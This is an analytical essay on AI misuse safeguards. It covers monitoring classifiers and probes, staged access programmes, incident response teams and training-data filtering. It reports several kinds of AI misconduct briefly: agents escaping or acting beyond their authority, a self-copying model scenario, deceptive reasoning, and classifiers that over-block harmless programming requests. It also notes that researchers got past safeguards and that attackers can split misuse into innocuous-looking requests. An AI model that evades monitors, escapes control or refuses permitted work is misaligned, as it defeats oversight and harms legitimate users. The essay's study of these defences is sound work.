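A developer can reuse most of a misuse-monitoring system for a new hazard, but not the part that separates harmful requests from legitimate ones. Misuse monitoring is automated and human review of how people use a model, meant to detect and stop harmful use. It covers customers' misuse of the developer's own service, which weight security does not prevent. The records, user accounts and procedures for banning people work for any hazard, but the written definition of harm, the examples for training and testing the software, and the experts who judge hard cases are usually specific to one.

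### The seven parts of a monitoring system

Suppose a customer asks a model about a virus. The developer's system records the exchange and links it to the customer's account. A classifier that takes little compute checks whether the exchange concerns biology. If it does, a slower and more accurate check determines whether the answer would help someone make a weapon, and blocks it if so. A specialist may then review the account. The developer can warn, restrict or ban the customer, and its engineers use any mistakes they find to improve the system.

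| Part | What carries over to a new hazard | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and retention | Storage, search tools, rules on who may read the records | Perhaps a longer retention period, if the misuse is slow |
| Account identity | Logins, detection of banned users who return | Little |
| Cheap first classifier | The method, and its place in the system | Examples of the new subject and a new threshold |
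| Stronger second check | The method, and the ability to stop an answer partway | A definition of harm, with training and test examples |
| Human review | Software for handling cases, rules for escalating them | Reviewers who know the subject |
| Enforcement | Warnings, restrictions and bans | A view of how serious each kind of misuse is |
| Feedback to the developer | Channels for reporting flaws, a procedure for fixing them | New test cases |

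Most of the hazard-specific work goes into the two classifiers and the human review, and without them the system would catch very little. Counting the rows would therefore make monitoring look more general than it is, as GAO's count of 36 capabilities did for disaster response. No developer appears to have published how the cost divides between the two columns. The best available evidence comes from developers that have extended a system from one hazard to another.

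### Training a classifier from a written list

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that makes the hazard-specific part easier to replace. The researchers first write a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes requests and answers in each category, and software translates and rephrases them to add variety. Finally, the researchers train a classifier on these examples and a pool of harmless ones.

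To adapt the classifier to a new hazard, a developer changes the list and repeats the process. Sharma and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They first wrote a constitution for all CBRN weapons, then another for chemical weapons alone. Their first prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. An improved version for chemical weapons refused only an extra 0.38% of conversations, but increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

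The improved method worked for both lists, but it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when applied to the full CBRN list, more than four times the rate for the shorter list. Chemical weapons are on both lists, so this is only weak evidence that the method would work for a hazard as different as cyberattack.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed for monitoring by checking exchanges in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier, and the whole system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computation.

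The improvement in refusals is smaller than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. When Cunningham and colleagues measured an older type of system with different settings, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the new design refused only about a third less. The new design reduced the extra computation by much more, to 3.5% of what the older one needed.

The new design makes it more practical to cover several hazards at once. Suppose a developer ran five classifiers for different hazards, each adding as much computation and refusing as many requests as Anthropic's, and no request triggered more than one. At the 2025 figures, they would more than double the computation needed to run the model and refuse an extra 1.9% of requests. At the 2026 figures, they would add about 5% to the computation and refuse 0.25% of requests. However, Cunningham and colleagues tested the new design only on CBRN weapons.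 A classifier for a subject that customers ask about more often, such as computer code, would probably send more requests to the second stage and refuse more of them.

A developer also needs to train a new probe for each new model, even if the hazard stays the same, because a probe uses one model's internal numbers.

### What OpenAI kept and what it rebuilt

OpenAI's extension of its biological monitoring to cyberattacks is the best-documented case of reuse. OpenAI introduced the biological system in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for the user. The first stage checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a model that reasons before answering decides which of three categories, if any, the content fits: help with weapons, high-risk work that also has legitimate uses, or low-risk general science.

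OpenAI worked with outside experts to write these definitions, tracing how someone might obtain or modify a known virus and where a model would make that easier. Biologists then labelled the test cases. OpenAI says the safeguards built on more than a year of work in biology and chemistry.

OpenAI could then add the same safeguards to other models fairly easily. In September 2025, for example, it enabled them for GPT-5-Codex, a model for programming.

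A new hazard required much more work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company treated as having "High" cyber capability. OpenAI kept the two stages, the three-level scheme and the practice of acting against accounts. But it needed a new analysis of how attackers work, new definitions, a new topic classifier and new test cases labelled by cybersecurity experts. OpenAI says this took months of intensive work.

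| | Biology, July 2025 | Cyber, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant content that the first stage caught | 96% | Over 90% |
| Harmful or high-risk content that the second stage caught | 84% | 78% of prompts, 89% of responses |
| Share of the second stage's flags that were correct | 65% | 37% for prompts, 24% for responses |
| Preparation | More than a year | Months |

The shorter preparation for cyber suggests that reuse reduced the lead time. But OpenAI gives only rough durations, and the two periods may not cover the same work. The cyber project might also have been faster because more people worked on it.

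These results support the earlier doubt about the 2024 expert survey, which treated input and output filtering as a single measure. OpenAI's biological and cyber filters share a design, but the biological filter could not replace the cyber filter without changes.

Even for one hazard, a developer may need more than one version of its monitoring system. OpenAI applies different cyber safeguards to Codex and to its API, which other companies use to build its models into their products. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit a customer's access through the API while it reviews suspicious activity.

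Anthropic extended its monitoring more gradually. According to Cyber Security News, the company developed six new cyber misuse probes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, automatically blocked high-risk cyber requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the company wanted to learn from these safeguards before widely releasing more capable models.

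One of those models, Claude Fable 5, followed in June. Its *System Card* (2026) shows that Anthropic kept its existing classifiers for chemical and biological weapons and added new ones, including one for cyber misuse. According to SC Media, the cyber safeguard also uses a probe followed by a stronger classifier, but Anthropic trained it on new examples of harmful cyber exchanges.

Reusing the design still took a lot of work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. Changing the classifier was quicker than building it. The US government restricted the model on 12 June after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past its safeguards, and by 30 June Anthropic had trained an improved classifier.

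### Classifiers that read the policy

Anthropic's classifiers learn the definition of harm during training, so the company has to retrain them whenever the definition changes. A policy-reading classifier avoids this because the developer supplies the written policy together with the text to check, and can change the policy at any time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and OpenAI describes the second stage of its cyber monitor as similar.

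With a policy reader, a developer could in principle have a crude monitor for a new hazard on the day it wrote the policy. But someone would first have to work out what the policy should forbid, and the developer wouldn't know how well the monitor worked until experts had labelled some test cases. Those labels can become outdated when the policy changes. OpenAI changed its cyber policy after collecting some of its test results, so those results apply to an earlier definition of harm.

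Policy readers may also perform worse than trained classifiers. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three versions of a general-purpose model that was given instructions instead of training for the task. The trained classifiers blocked more misuse attempts, refused fewer harmless requests and needed less computation. But the general-purpose model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, and the difference may be smaller for a newer model trained specifically to apply policies. A developer could reasonably use a policy reader until a trained classifier is ready.

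### Why cyberattack is harder to monitor

In biology, some requests have almost no innocent explanation. OpenAI reserves its most serious category for help that is "unlikely to have any legitimate use". In cybersecurity, a harmful request can be identical to a legitimate one. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in a program may want to repair it or use it in an attack.

Biology has this problem too, as Anthropic acknowledged when it launched Fable 5, but OpenAI's test results suggest it is worse for cyber. About three quarters of the responses flagged by the cyber monitor were low-risk, compared with about a third of the content flagged by the biological monitor. OpenAI chose difficult cases for both tests, so neither figure applies to ordinary traffic, and the two sets may not have been equally difficult. OpenAI warns that false alarms create more work for reviewers and can delay the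 discovery of real attackers.

Anthropic deals with the ambiguity by designing its classifiers to block not only harmful requests but also ambiguous ones and some that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the improved classifier of June 2026 flags even more harmless programming requests. CyberScoop quotes the company as admitting at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

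In September Anthropic relaxed the rules for Fable 5.1 to allow some searches for software vulnerabilities. This was the second time within three months of launch that the company had changed what its cyber safeguards block. A developer that budgets only for building the hazard-specific part of a monitoring system will underestimate its cost, because it will also have to keep updating that part.

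OpenAI relies more on the customer's behaviour over time. Logged-in users of GPT-5.3-Codex had access to advanced cyber abilities by default, but OpenAI recorded strikes against accounts and sent some cases to experts. Customers who often used high-risk functions had to verify their identity. The company reasoned that severe cyberattacks are campaigns of many actions, so a single request reveals little. When the classifier can't tell what a customer intends, this approach relies more on the shared parts of the system.

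Both companies also send some suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Fable 5 passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed them to GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. A customer whose harmless request triggers the classifier still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. A developer can do the same for any hazard if it has a useful model that lacks the dangerous ability.

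A misuse-monitoring system is harder to reuse for an AI agent that acts outside its authority. If the agent works for the developer itself, there is no customer to identify or ban. OpenAI began monitoring its own staff's use of Codex about five months before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This monitoring grew out of earlier work on checking models' written reasoning for signs of deception, not out of the biological monitor. At that time the checks took place only after the agent had acted, and OpenAI acknowledged that they could not prevent harm.

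Sharma and colleagues suggest that a constitution could also cover a misaligned model, but they tested their classifiers only on weapons. The records and case-handling software should still be useful for monitoring agents. The definition of harm would have to change, because a command that is acceptable in one task may exceed the agent's authority in another.

### What is the shared machinery worth?

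The earlier worked example treated each hazard-specific safeguard as a separate purchase costing 12. Suppose instead that 8 of the 12 pays for machinery that all the safeguards share. Covering six hazards would then cost 32 instead of 72, and the expected net benefit would be 13 instead of minus 27. The general safeguard nets 7, so it would no longer be the best choice. With six hazards, full coverage is better than the general safeguard only if the shared machinery accounts for more than about 57% of the cost of each hazard-specific safeguard.

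The developer could also build the shared machinery first and add the rest when a hazard appears. In the earlier example, waiting to build the whole safeguard produced a net gain of about 12 if half the harm came before it was ready. If building the machinery early reduced that share to a quarter, the net gain would be about 22, regardless of how many hazards were on the list. If building it early saved no time, the net gain would be about 11, slightly less than from waiting.

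These figures are invented, and OpenAI's two projects are too few to show how much time a developer would save. The projects do suggest that the machinery alone isn't enough. A developer could save more time by also finding the experts, drafting the definitions and collecting some test cases in advance for the most likely hazards. That preparation costs far less than running a finished monitor, but most of it would be wasted on a hazard that never appeared.

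The parts of a monitoring system that can be reused across hazards are more likely than hazard-specific parts to be worth their cost if no severe hazard appears. OpenAI distinguishes severe cyber operations from ordinary abuse such as phishing, simple malware and opportunistic ransomware. Ordinary abuse already happens, so a company benefits now from being able to trace and ban the accounts responsible, while a classifier for biological weapons has no comparable side benefit. Basic account controls and enforcement are therefore plausible candidates for no-regret safeguards at a company with many customers, though nobody has measured whether the benefits cover the cost.

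### What monitoring can't see

Monitoring works only where the developer or a cooperative host runs the model, so it misses stolen copies and open-weight models that people run themselves. The publisher of an open-weight model can supply a classifier with it, but can't make anyone use it. Better monitoring of closed models may therefore push some misuse towards open ones, and this shift would appear in the developer's records as a fall in misuse.

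Monitoring is more limited for businesses whose agreements bar the developer from storing their conversations. A classifier can still check each exchange and block it as it happens, but reviewers can't reread it later, and the developer can't use it to improve its tests.

When a company builds a product on another developer's model, the developer may receive thousands of people's requests through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach a safety identifier to their traffic, which links risky behaviour to a particular end user. OpenAI can then act against that person without cutting off the product's other users. The identifier can be reused for any hazard, but it only covers traffic from companies that attach it.

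Slow misuse is hard to detect because it can last longer than the developer keeps its records. In its biological threat model, OpenAI expected that someone would need to use the model persistently for weeks or months to cause harm. A developer that deletes its records after a few days would see only part of that activity. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki, Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and similarly capable models. If so, its reviewers could not reread several months of activity, and would have to rely on any separate record the company kept of earlier warnings.

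A dangerous project may consist mostly of requests that are harmless individually. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks of its cyber safeguards and considers it under-studied. Account histories can help reveal the pattern for any hazard. But a developer sees only its own traffic, so it may miss a project split across several companies' models.

### Privacy and other purposes

Keeping records longer and connecting more accounts helps a developer detect slow misuse, but it also reduces privacy for everyone else. OpenAI ran its two-stage system on all ChatGPT agent traffic, so software checked every conversation for biological content even though few customers were likely to be interested in weapons. Human reviewers could examine some accounts, and OpenAI said it might notify the police in extreme cases.

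The 1% figure for extra computation leaves out these costs. Customers bear them whether or not a hazard appears, so monitoring can be cheap for the company and still fail the no-regret test for society. A large store of private conversations also attracts thieves, so more monitoring can require more spending on security.

A developer can reduce the loss of privacy and still do some monitoring by keeping only the exchanges that a classifier flags, or by deleting the text and keeping a count of warnings against each account. Either choice would make it harder to investigate a hazard that nobody was looking for at the time. Full records are most valuable against unexpected hazards, so the strongest reason to keep them is also a reason to collect information with no particular danger in mind.

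Shared machinery also makes it easier to monitor for purposes other than preventing severe harm. Besides its cyber and biological classifiers, Anthropic's Fable 5 has classifiers for distillation attempts and frontier AI development. Anthropic says it is concerned about speeding up other developers that may lack comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the classifier for frontier AI development also protects its business.

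According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic initially did not notify customers when the safeguard for AI development affected their requests. Within two days of launch, Anthropic changed the safeguard to pass such requests to an Opus model, as the other new safeguards did.

Anthropic's safety concern may well be sincere, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the commercial interest influenced the decision. A government could likewise press a developer to watch for political activity, using the same accounts and records that help detect work on weapons. Adding a new subject to a monitoring system takes less work than building a whole one, so the time to restrict the system's purposes is when the developer builds it.

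## Do staged access and response teams carry over from one hazard to the next?

Most of the procedure for staged access, including identity checks, contracts and user tiers, carries over from one hazard to the next. For each new hazard, though, the developer has to decide again whom to trust and what to let them do. A response team can likewise use the same on-call staff and power to withdraw a model whatever goes wrong, but it needs outside specialists to judge how serious an incident is and to limit the damage.

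### How staged access works

OpenAI started a staged-access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that restrictions meant for attackers had got in the way of legitimate security work, because harmful and legitimate requests can look the same. OpenAI therefore decided to check the person as well as the request.

OpenAI later added more tiers and trained a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest ones. By May there were three levels, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

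| Access | Who gets it | What the model will do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Any customer | General work and programming, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Defenders whom OpenAI has vetted | Analyse malware, assess software flaws, check that a repair works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group protecting critical infrastructure, with stronger checks | Simulate attacks on systems that the user has permission to test |

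OpenAI illustrates the difference with a known software flaw. When a user asks for a working attack on it, the default model refuses and offers safer help, while the model with trusted access writes the attack so that the user can test a repair. When the user then asks to try the attack on a live website, the trusted-access model refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to do it and tests the program on a local copy. The request includes no proof that the user owns the website, so protection at the highest level of access depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets users and monitors what they do.

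At first, GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that an updated version scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

Individuals apply by verifying their identity online, and companies can apply for a whole team. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may limit the permissive models where it can't see how people use them, for example when a customer's agreement bars it from keeping data. Since June, individual users of the most permissive models have also needed extra protection against phishing, because a thief who took over a vetted account would gain the access that vetting is meant to restrict.

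Companies also sign a contract. Under OpenAI's terms, a customer may use the programme only for approved defensive work by its own staff, must report suspected misuse immediately, and must cover third parties' claims if someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms. Most of these clauses would work equally well for biology. A lawyer adapting them would mainly have to replace the definitions of approved work and abuse, which are specific to cybersecurity.

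OpenAI expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying identities, limiting customers to approved uses and detecting misuse. These conditions are sensible, but the May announcement sets no measurable standard for any of them, so outsiders can't tell when the company has met them.

### From fake text to software flaws to biology

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 worked quite differently. In February OpenAI announced the model, which could write fairly convincing text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI had no way to take one back. It did share larger versions early with a few research groups and published a standard legal agreement for such sharing, which is the closest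 2019 equivalent to the contracts of 2026.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, by contrast, gave selected organisations access to a single powerful model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, saying the software industry needed time to prepare for the model's ability to find security flaws (Willison, 2026). *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

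In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic chose organisations for which an attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. OpenAI also used staged access for GPT-6 Astra in September, when it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

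Anthropic has since extended the approach to biology. Alongside Claude Fable 5.1, it announced a programme, developed with the US government, to give scientists access to Mythos 5.1's advanced biology abilities. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, both giving access to the same model. The public can use that model as Fable 5.2, but with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Both programmes retain data for 30 days by default.

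Anthropic could therefore reuse the model, the division into public and restricted versions, and the rule on data. It still needed a second application process, because evidence that someone is a legitimate defender of computer networks doesn't show that they should work with biological viruses.

In cybersecurity, a developer can often decide whether to grant access by asking who owns the servers, because a company may attack its own or hire someone to do it. Nobody can give permission on behalf of the people an escaped virus would infect, so a developer vetting biologists has to judge whether the laboratory and the experiment are safe. The staff who check security companies probably can't do that.

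Early access is also more useful to defenders in cybersecurity than in biology. A company that finds a flaw in its software can fix it, and attackers can no longer exploit the flaw once users install the fix. A biologist with early access might make progress on a vaccine, but even the Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. Staged access in biology may still keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it, but it gives society less of a head start.

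Staged access helps least against an AI agent that acts outside its authority, because vetting the user doesn't control the agent. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI model. The agents therefore escaped while access was about as narrow as it can be. Limiting a model to fewer users does reduce the number of places where a similar escape could happen.

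### What does the extra time buy?

Glasswing gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had similar models, and some used it well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

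Progress was much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds "something fishy" in the data and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for the low number of repairs. Software makers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time had not yet passed. Publishing the details earlier would have helped attackers, but withholding them meant that outsiders couldn't check most of the findings. The best evidence in Anthropic's favour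 is a review, done mostly by six independent security firms, of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. The reviewers confirmed about 91% as real and 62% as serious.

More time helps only if there are enough people to use it, whether Schneier or Anthropic is right about the data. A model that found flaws twice as fast would have done little for maintainers who were already overwhelmed, and paying for more programmers might have helped them more than another month of restricted access.

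A developer can also use the time staged access provides to build a hazard-specific safeguard. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos generally and that, as far as it knew, neither did any other developer. Two months of staged access gave Anthropic enough time to build the cyber classifier it released with Fable 5 later in June, but that classifier did not satisfy the US government.

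By August Anthropic had also found a way to serve more defenders without trusting each one with direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run the model in the background and return only a specified output, such as a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The user can't ask the model to write an attack. A developer could build similar tools for biology if the output were harmless by itself, but a scientist who needs to ask open-ended questions would still need direct access.

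In the earlier worked example, a general safeguard was most valuable when it slowed the harm long enough for a specific safeguard to be ready. Staged access can work this way, but only if the developer builds the specific safeguard during the delay; otherwise, the hazard will be the same when access widens.

### Who is left out, and who decides?

Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. The shortfall is smaller than it looks because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But those repairs don't protect the software that a small hospital writes for itself.

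Staged access also withholds useful abilities from honest users with no interest in security. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and between April and June nobody outside the programme could use it to write ordinary software or study a disease. A developer can reduce this loss by restricting one ability instead of the whole model, as Anthropic later did with Fable. That requires a classifier good enough to distinguish uses of that ability from other uses, which is one of the safeguards the delay was meant to allow time to build.

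Staged access also gives power to the people who choose the users. OpenAI can suspend a customer from its trusted-access programme at its "sole discretion" and without a refund. It also has a partner programme in which vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers, which presumably gives them an advantage over competitors that OpenAI hasn't approved. Outsiders need some way to check whether a company uses this power fairly.

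Governments can gain the same power. Leicht expects the US government to tighten its control over advanced AI, starting with informal requests that developers have good reason to accept. He thinks the security risks are real and some control is inevitable, so he wants to divide the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies.

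Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects more strongly to official gatekeepers in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that a licensing body would concentrate too much power over a technology with so many uses, and that America and its allies need the technology to spread quickly through the economy. He would rather have independent private organisations verify developers' claims about their safeguards. Those organisations could also check whom a developer turns away and why, which would address part of Leicht's worry without creating a licence.

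### When rivals catch up

Staged access loses most of its effect once people can get the same ability elsewhere without vetting. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had already said in February that it expected cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2019, when two recent graduates published their own version of the full GPT-2 before OpenAI released the original.

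Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding software flaws. If he is right, restricting Mythos did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic says Mythos is better, but accepts that many public models can also find large numbers of flaws.

An attacker has to exploit a flaw as well as find it, and models differ more in their ability to exploit flaws than to find them. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says that its later model Claude Opus 5 finds flaws at close to the rate of Mythos 5 but is considerably worse at developing attacks. Anthropic lets ordinary users of Opus 5 search source code for flaws but blocks requests to write attacks. This is sensible because it restricts the ability that is still rare among models. In biology, a developer would have to work out which abilities to restrict on the same basis, and revise that choice as other models improve.

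Once rivals have caught up, the drawbacks of restricting access remain but the benefits shrink, so a developer has good reason to relax the restrictions. Anthropic has proposed that developers may lower a required safeguard if a competitor passes the same capability threshold without one, but Mengesha points out that this relaxes commitments without reducing the harm. Two developers could also each cite the other as a reason to lower their safeguards. Such a rule should at least require evidence that people can use the rival model to do the same harm.

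### What does a response team do?

A response team takes over when prevention fails. Much of its routine is the same whatever the hazard.

| Step | Useful for any hazard | Needs specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Usage records, alerts, a channel for outside reports | Recognising early signs of a particular kind of harm |
| Triage | Staff on call, a severity scale, rules for alerting senior managers | Judging whether the danger is real and how fast it is growing |
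| Restriction | Power to disable a tool, an account or a whole model | Knowing who depends on what the team is about to disable |
| Notification | Contact lists, secure channels, a record of who knows what | Deciding whether early disclosure will help victims or attackers |
| Review | A timeline, a list of changes, someone who checks that they happen | Explaining why the safeguard failed |

For a cyberattack, the specialists may come from a national computer-emergency team. For a suspected outbreak, the response team needs public-health officials and laboratories. For an AI agent that has exceeded its authority, the response team needs the engineers who trained and ran the agent, and preferably outside evaluators too, because those engineers would be investigating their own work.

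Triage is probably the hardest step to carry over. Before telling a maintainer about a software flaw that Claude has reported, Anthropic or an outside firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, and checks whether a fix already exists. Even with six firms helping, Anthropic had assessed fewer than a third of the flaws that Claude rated serious. But a team that suspects a customer has obtained working instructions for a pathogen can't safely check by following them. It has to rely on the judgement of experts, who are unlikely to work for an AI company.

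A developer can withdraw a hosted model whatever the hazard, but this does not affect stolen copies or open-weight models. Withdrawal can also cut off defenders. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, its order also covered Mythos 5, the version that vetted partners were using, so the partners lost access too. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Tiers of users let a response team cut off the public while defenders keep working, provided the team has the authority to treat the two groups separately.

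Even notification can't follow the same timetable for every hazard. Security researchers usually keep a software flaw secret until the maker has repaired it, because publicity helps attackers. In an outbreak, secrecy lets the disease spread, and international health rules require countries to report certain events within a fixed time. A response team that kept a biological incident secret in the same way would make things worse.

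It may also be unclear who is in charge when an incident crosses categories. In the United States, each sector of critical infrastructure has a designated agency that convenes its companies. If an AI-assisted attack on a water company's computers also disables a laboratory, several agencies may each expect another to lead.

### Why do companies share too little?

Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies focus on prevention and neglect how developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. He calls this the coordination gap, and thinks it exists because each company pays for its own preparation while most of the benefits go to others.

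Suppose each of five developers would lose 10 units, in staff time and embarrassment, by sharing information about incidents, and each one's information would benefit every developer, including itself, by 4. If all five share, each gains 20 and loses 10, for a net gain of 10. But a developer that stops sharing while the others continue has a net gain of 16, so each has a reason to stop, and if they all do, nobody gains anything. Including the benefit to the public would make the total loss larger, but it wouldn't give any company more reason to share.

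Mengesha adds that companies may prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger for withdrawing a model limits what managers can do when competition is fierce and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. Choosing the trigger is also risky. If it is too sensitive, repeated false alarms lead people to stop believing it, and if it is not sensitive enough, harm builds up unnoticed.

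Uncertainty about the danger makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could prevent a simulated climate catastrophe by paying enough into a common fund. When nobody knew how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI developers don't know where the dangerous thresholds are either, and often don't know what other developers would do on reaching one, though the analogy is only partial.

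Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans to close the coordination gap. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Exercises and real incidents would lead to new ones. Each plan would state what would cause the company or agency to act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside.

One of Mengesha's scenarios is a model that copies itself to outside servers but can't improve itself further. Suppose the developer plans to ask the cloud company to shut down the servers within an hour, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. Each plan is reasonable by itself, and anyone who read both would see the conflict. Without the registry, the two companies might discover it during the emergency. The registry could also show that several plans rely on the same small group of outside virologists.

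Mengesha suggests that transparency alone may improve coordination substantially. It would probably help with conflicts like the one over the servers, because neither company wants the plans to fail. It would help less with the five developers in the invented example, who already know they would all be better off sharing. The more demanding parts of the proposal matter more for them. A company with a good plan might get easier access to government contracts or public computing power, and one that failed to act when its own trigger went off would forfeit a bond.

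The proposal has other weaknesses, most of which Mengesha acknowledges. A company could file an impressive plan that it can't carry out, or managers could mistake having a plan for being prepared. Companies might also pressure the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. Mengesha still argues that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions learn by practising. That argument is persuasive only if they actually practise. Britain had a pandemic plan for years before Covid-19, but it was little use when the pandemic came.

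### What if no severe hazard appears?

Glasswing would have brought some benefits even if no AI model were ever used in an attack, because human hackers exploit the same software flaws. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview also helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But these benefits come from letting defenders use the model, which a general release would also have done. Keeping everyone else out has no comparable benefit without AI-assisted attacks, so the restriction fails the strict no-regret test.

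Delaying wider access can still be low-regret if the delay is short. A developer can widen access to a hosted model at any time, but it can't recall weights it has published. OpenAI, for example, held back the full GPT-2 model for nine months and reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have been unnecessary. It probably cost little because the model had few commercial uses, but the same delay for a leading model in 2026 would cost far more.

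The general parts of a response team are better candidates for no-regret safeguards. Any AI company with many customers deals with outages, stolen accounts and ordinary hacking, so staff on call and a tested way to disable a feature are useful every year. Agreements with public-health bodies would be of little use if no biological hazard appeared, but they cost little to set up. Keeping virologists on staff for an emergency would be much more expensive, and a developer could justify it only by the harm they might prevent.

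The cheapest version of Mengesha's registry needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so little would be lost if the scenarios never happened. A bond large enough to make a company withdraw a profitable model, however, would tie up a lot of money even if it were never triggered.

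## Which safeguards serve one hazard only, and what is lost if it never appears?

Removing dangerous biology from a model's training data and detecting conversations about nuclear weapons would be almost useless if the hazards they target never appeared. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing widely used software would still stop attackers who don't use AI. Labels for AI-generated pictures and recordings have no use without AI, but labels meant to protect an election can also help expose a fraud.

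The salvage value of a hazard-specific safeguard is what it is still worth for other uses if its hazard never appears. In the earlier worked example, a safeguard that cost 12 and saved 50 was worth building only if the chance of its hazard exceeded 24%. If other uses recovered half the cost when the hazard did not appear, that threshold would fall to about 14%. If they recovered three quarters, it would fall to about 7%.

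| Safeguard | What it does | Main cost | Lead time | Use if its AI hazard stays absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering biology from training data | Keeps a model from learning dangerous biology | A little computation, and some loss of useful biology | A whole training run | Almost none |
| Nuclear classifier | Flags conversations about developing nuclear weapons | Experts' time | More than a year | Almost none |
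| DNA synthesis screening | Stops suspicious orders for genetic material | Checks on orders and customers | Years, if it needs a law | Stops misuse without AI |
| Software repair | Removes flaws before attackers find them | Programmers' time and computation | Months to years | Stops human hackers |
| Labelling of synthetic media | Shows that AI made a picture or recording | Agreement on a common standard | Until most companies adopt it | Helps against other kinds of AI fakery |

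### Removing dangerous biology from training data

Developers usually make a model safer after training it, by teaching it to refuse harmful requests or by suppressing some of its knowledge. Anyone with a copy of the weights can undo this by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on chosen text). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material in the first place.

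The researchers filtered the training documents in two stages. Software first searched every document for terms common in writing about dangerous biology, and kept the roughly 92% that had few or none. A small language model then examined the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the search had flagged.

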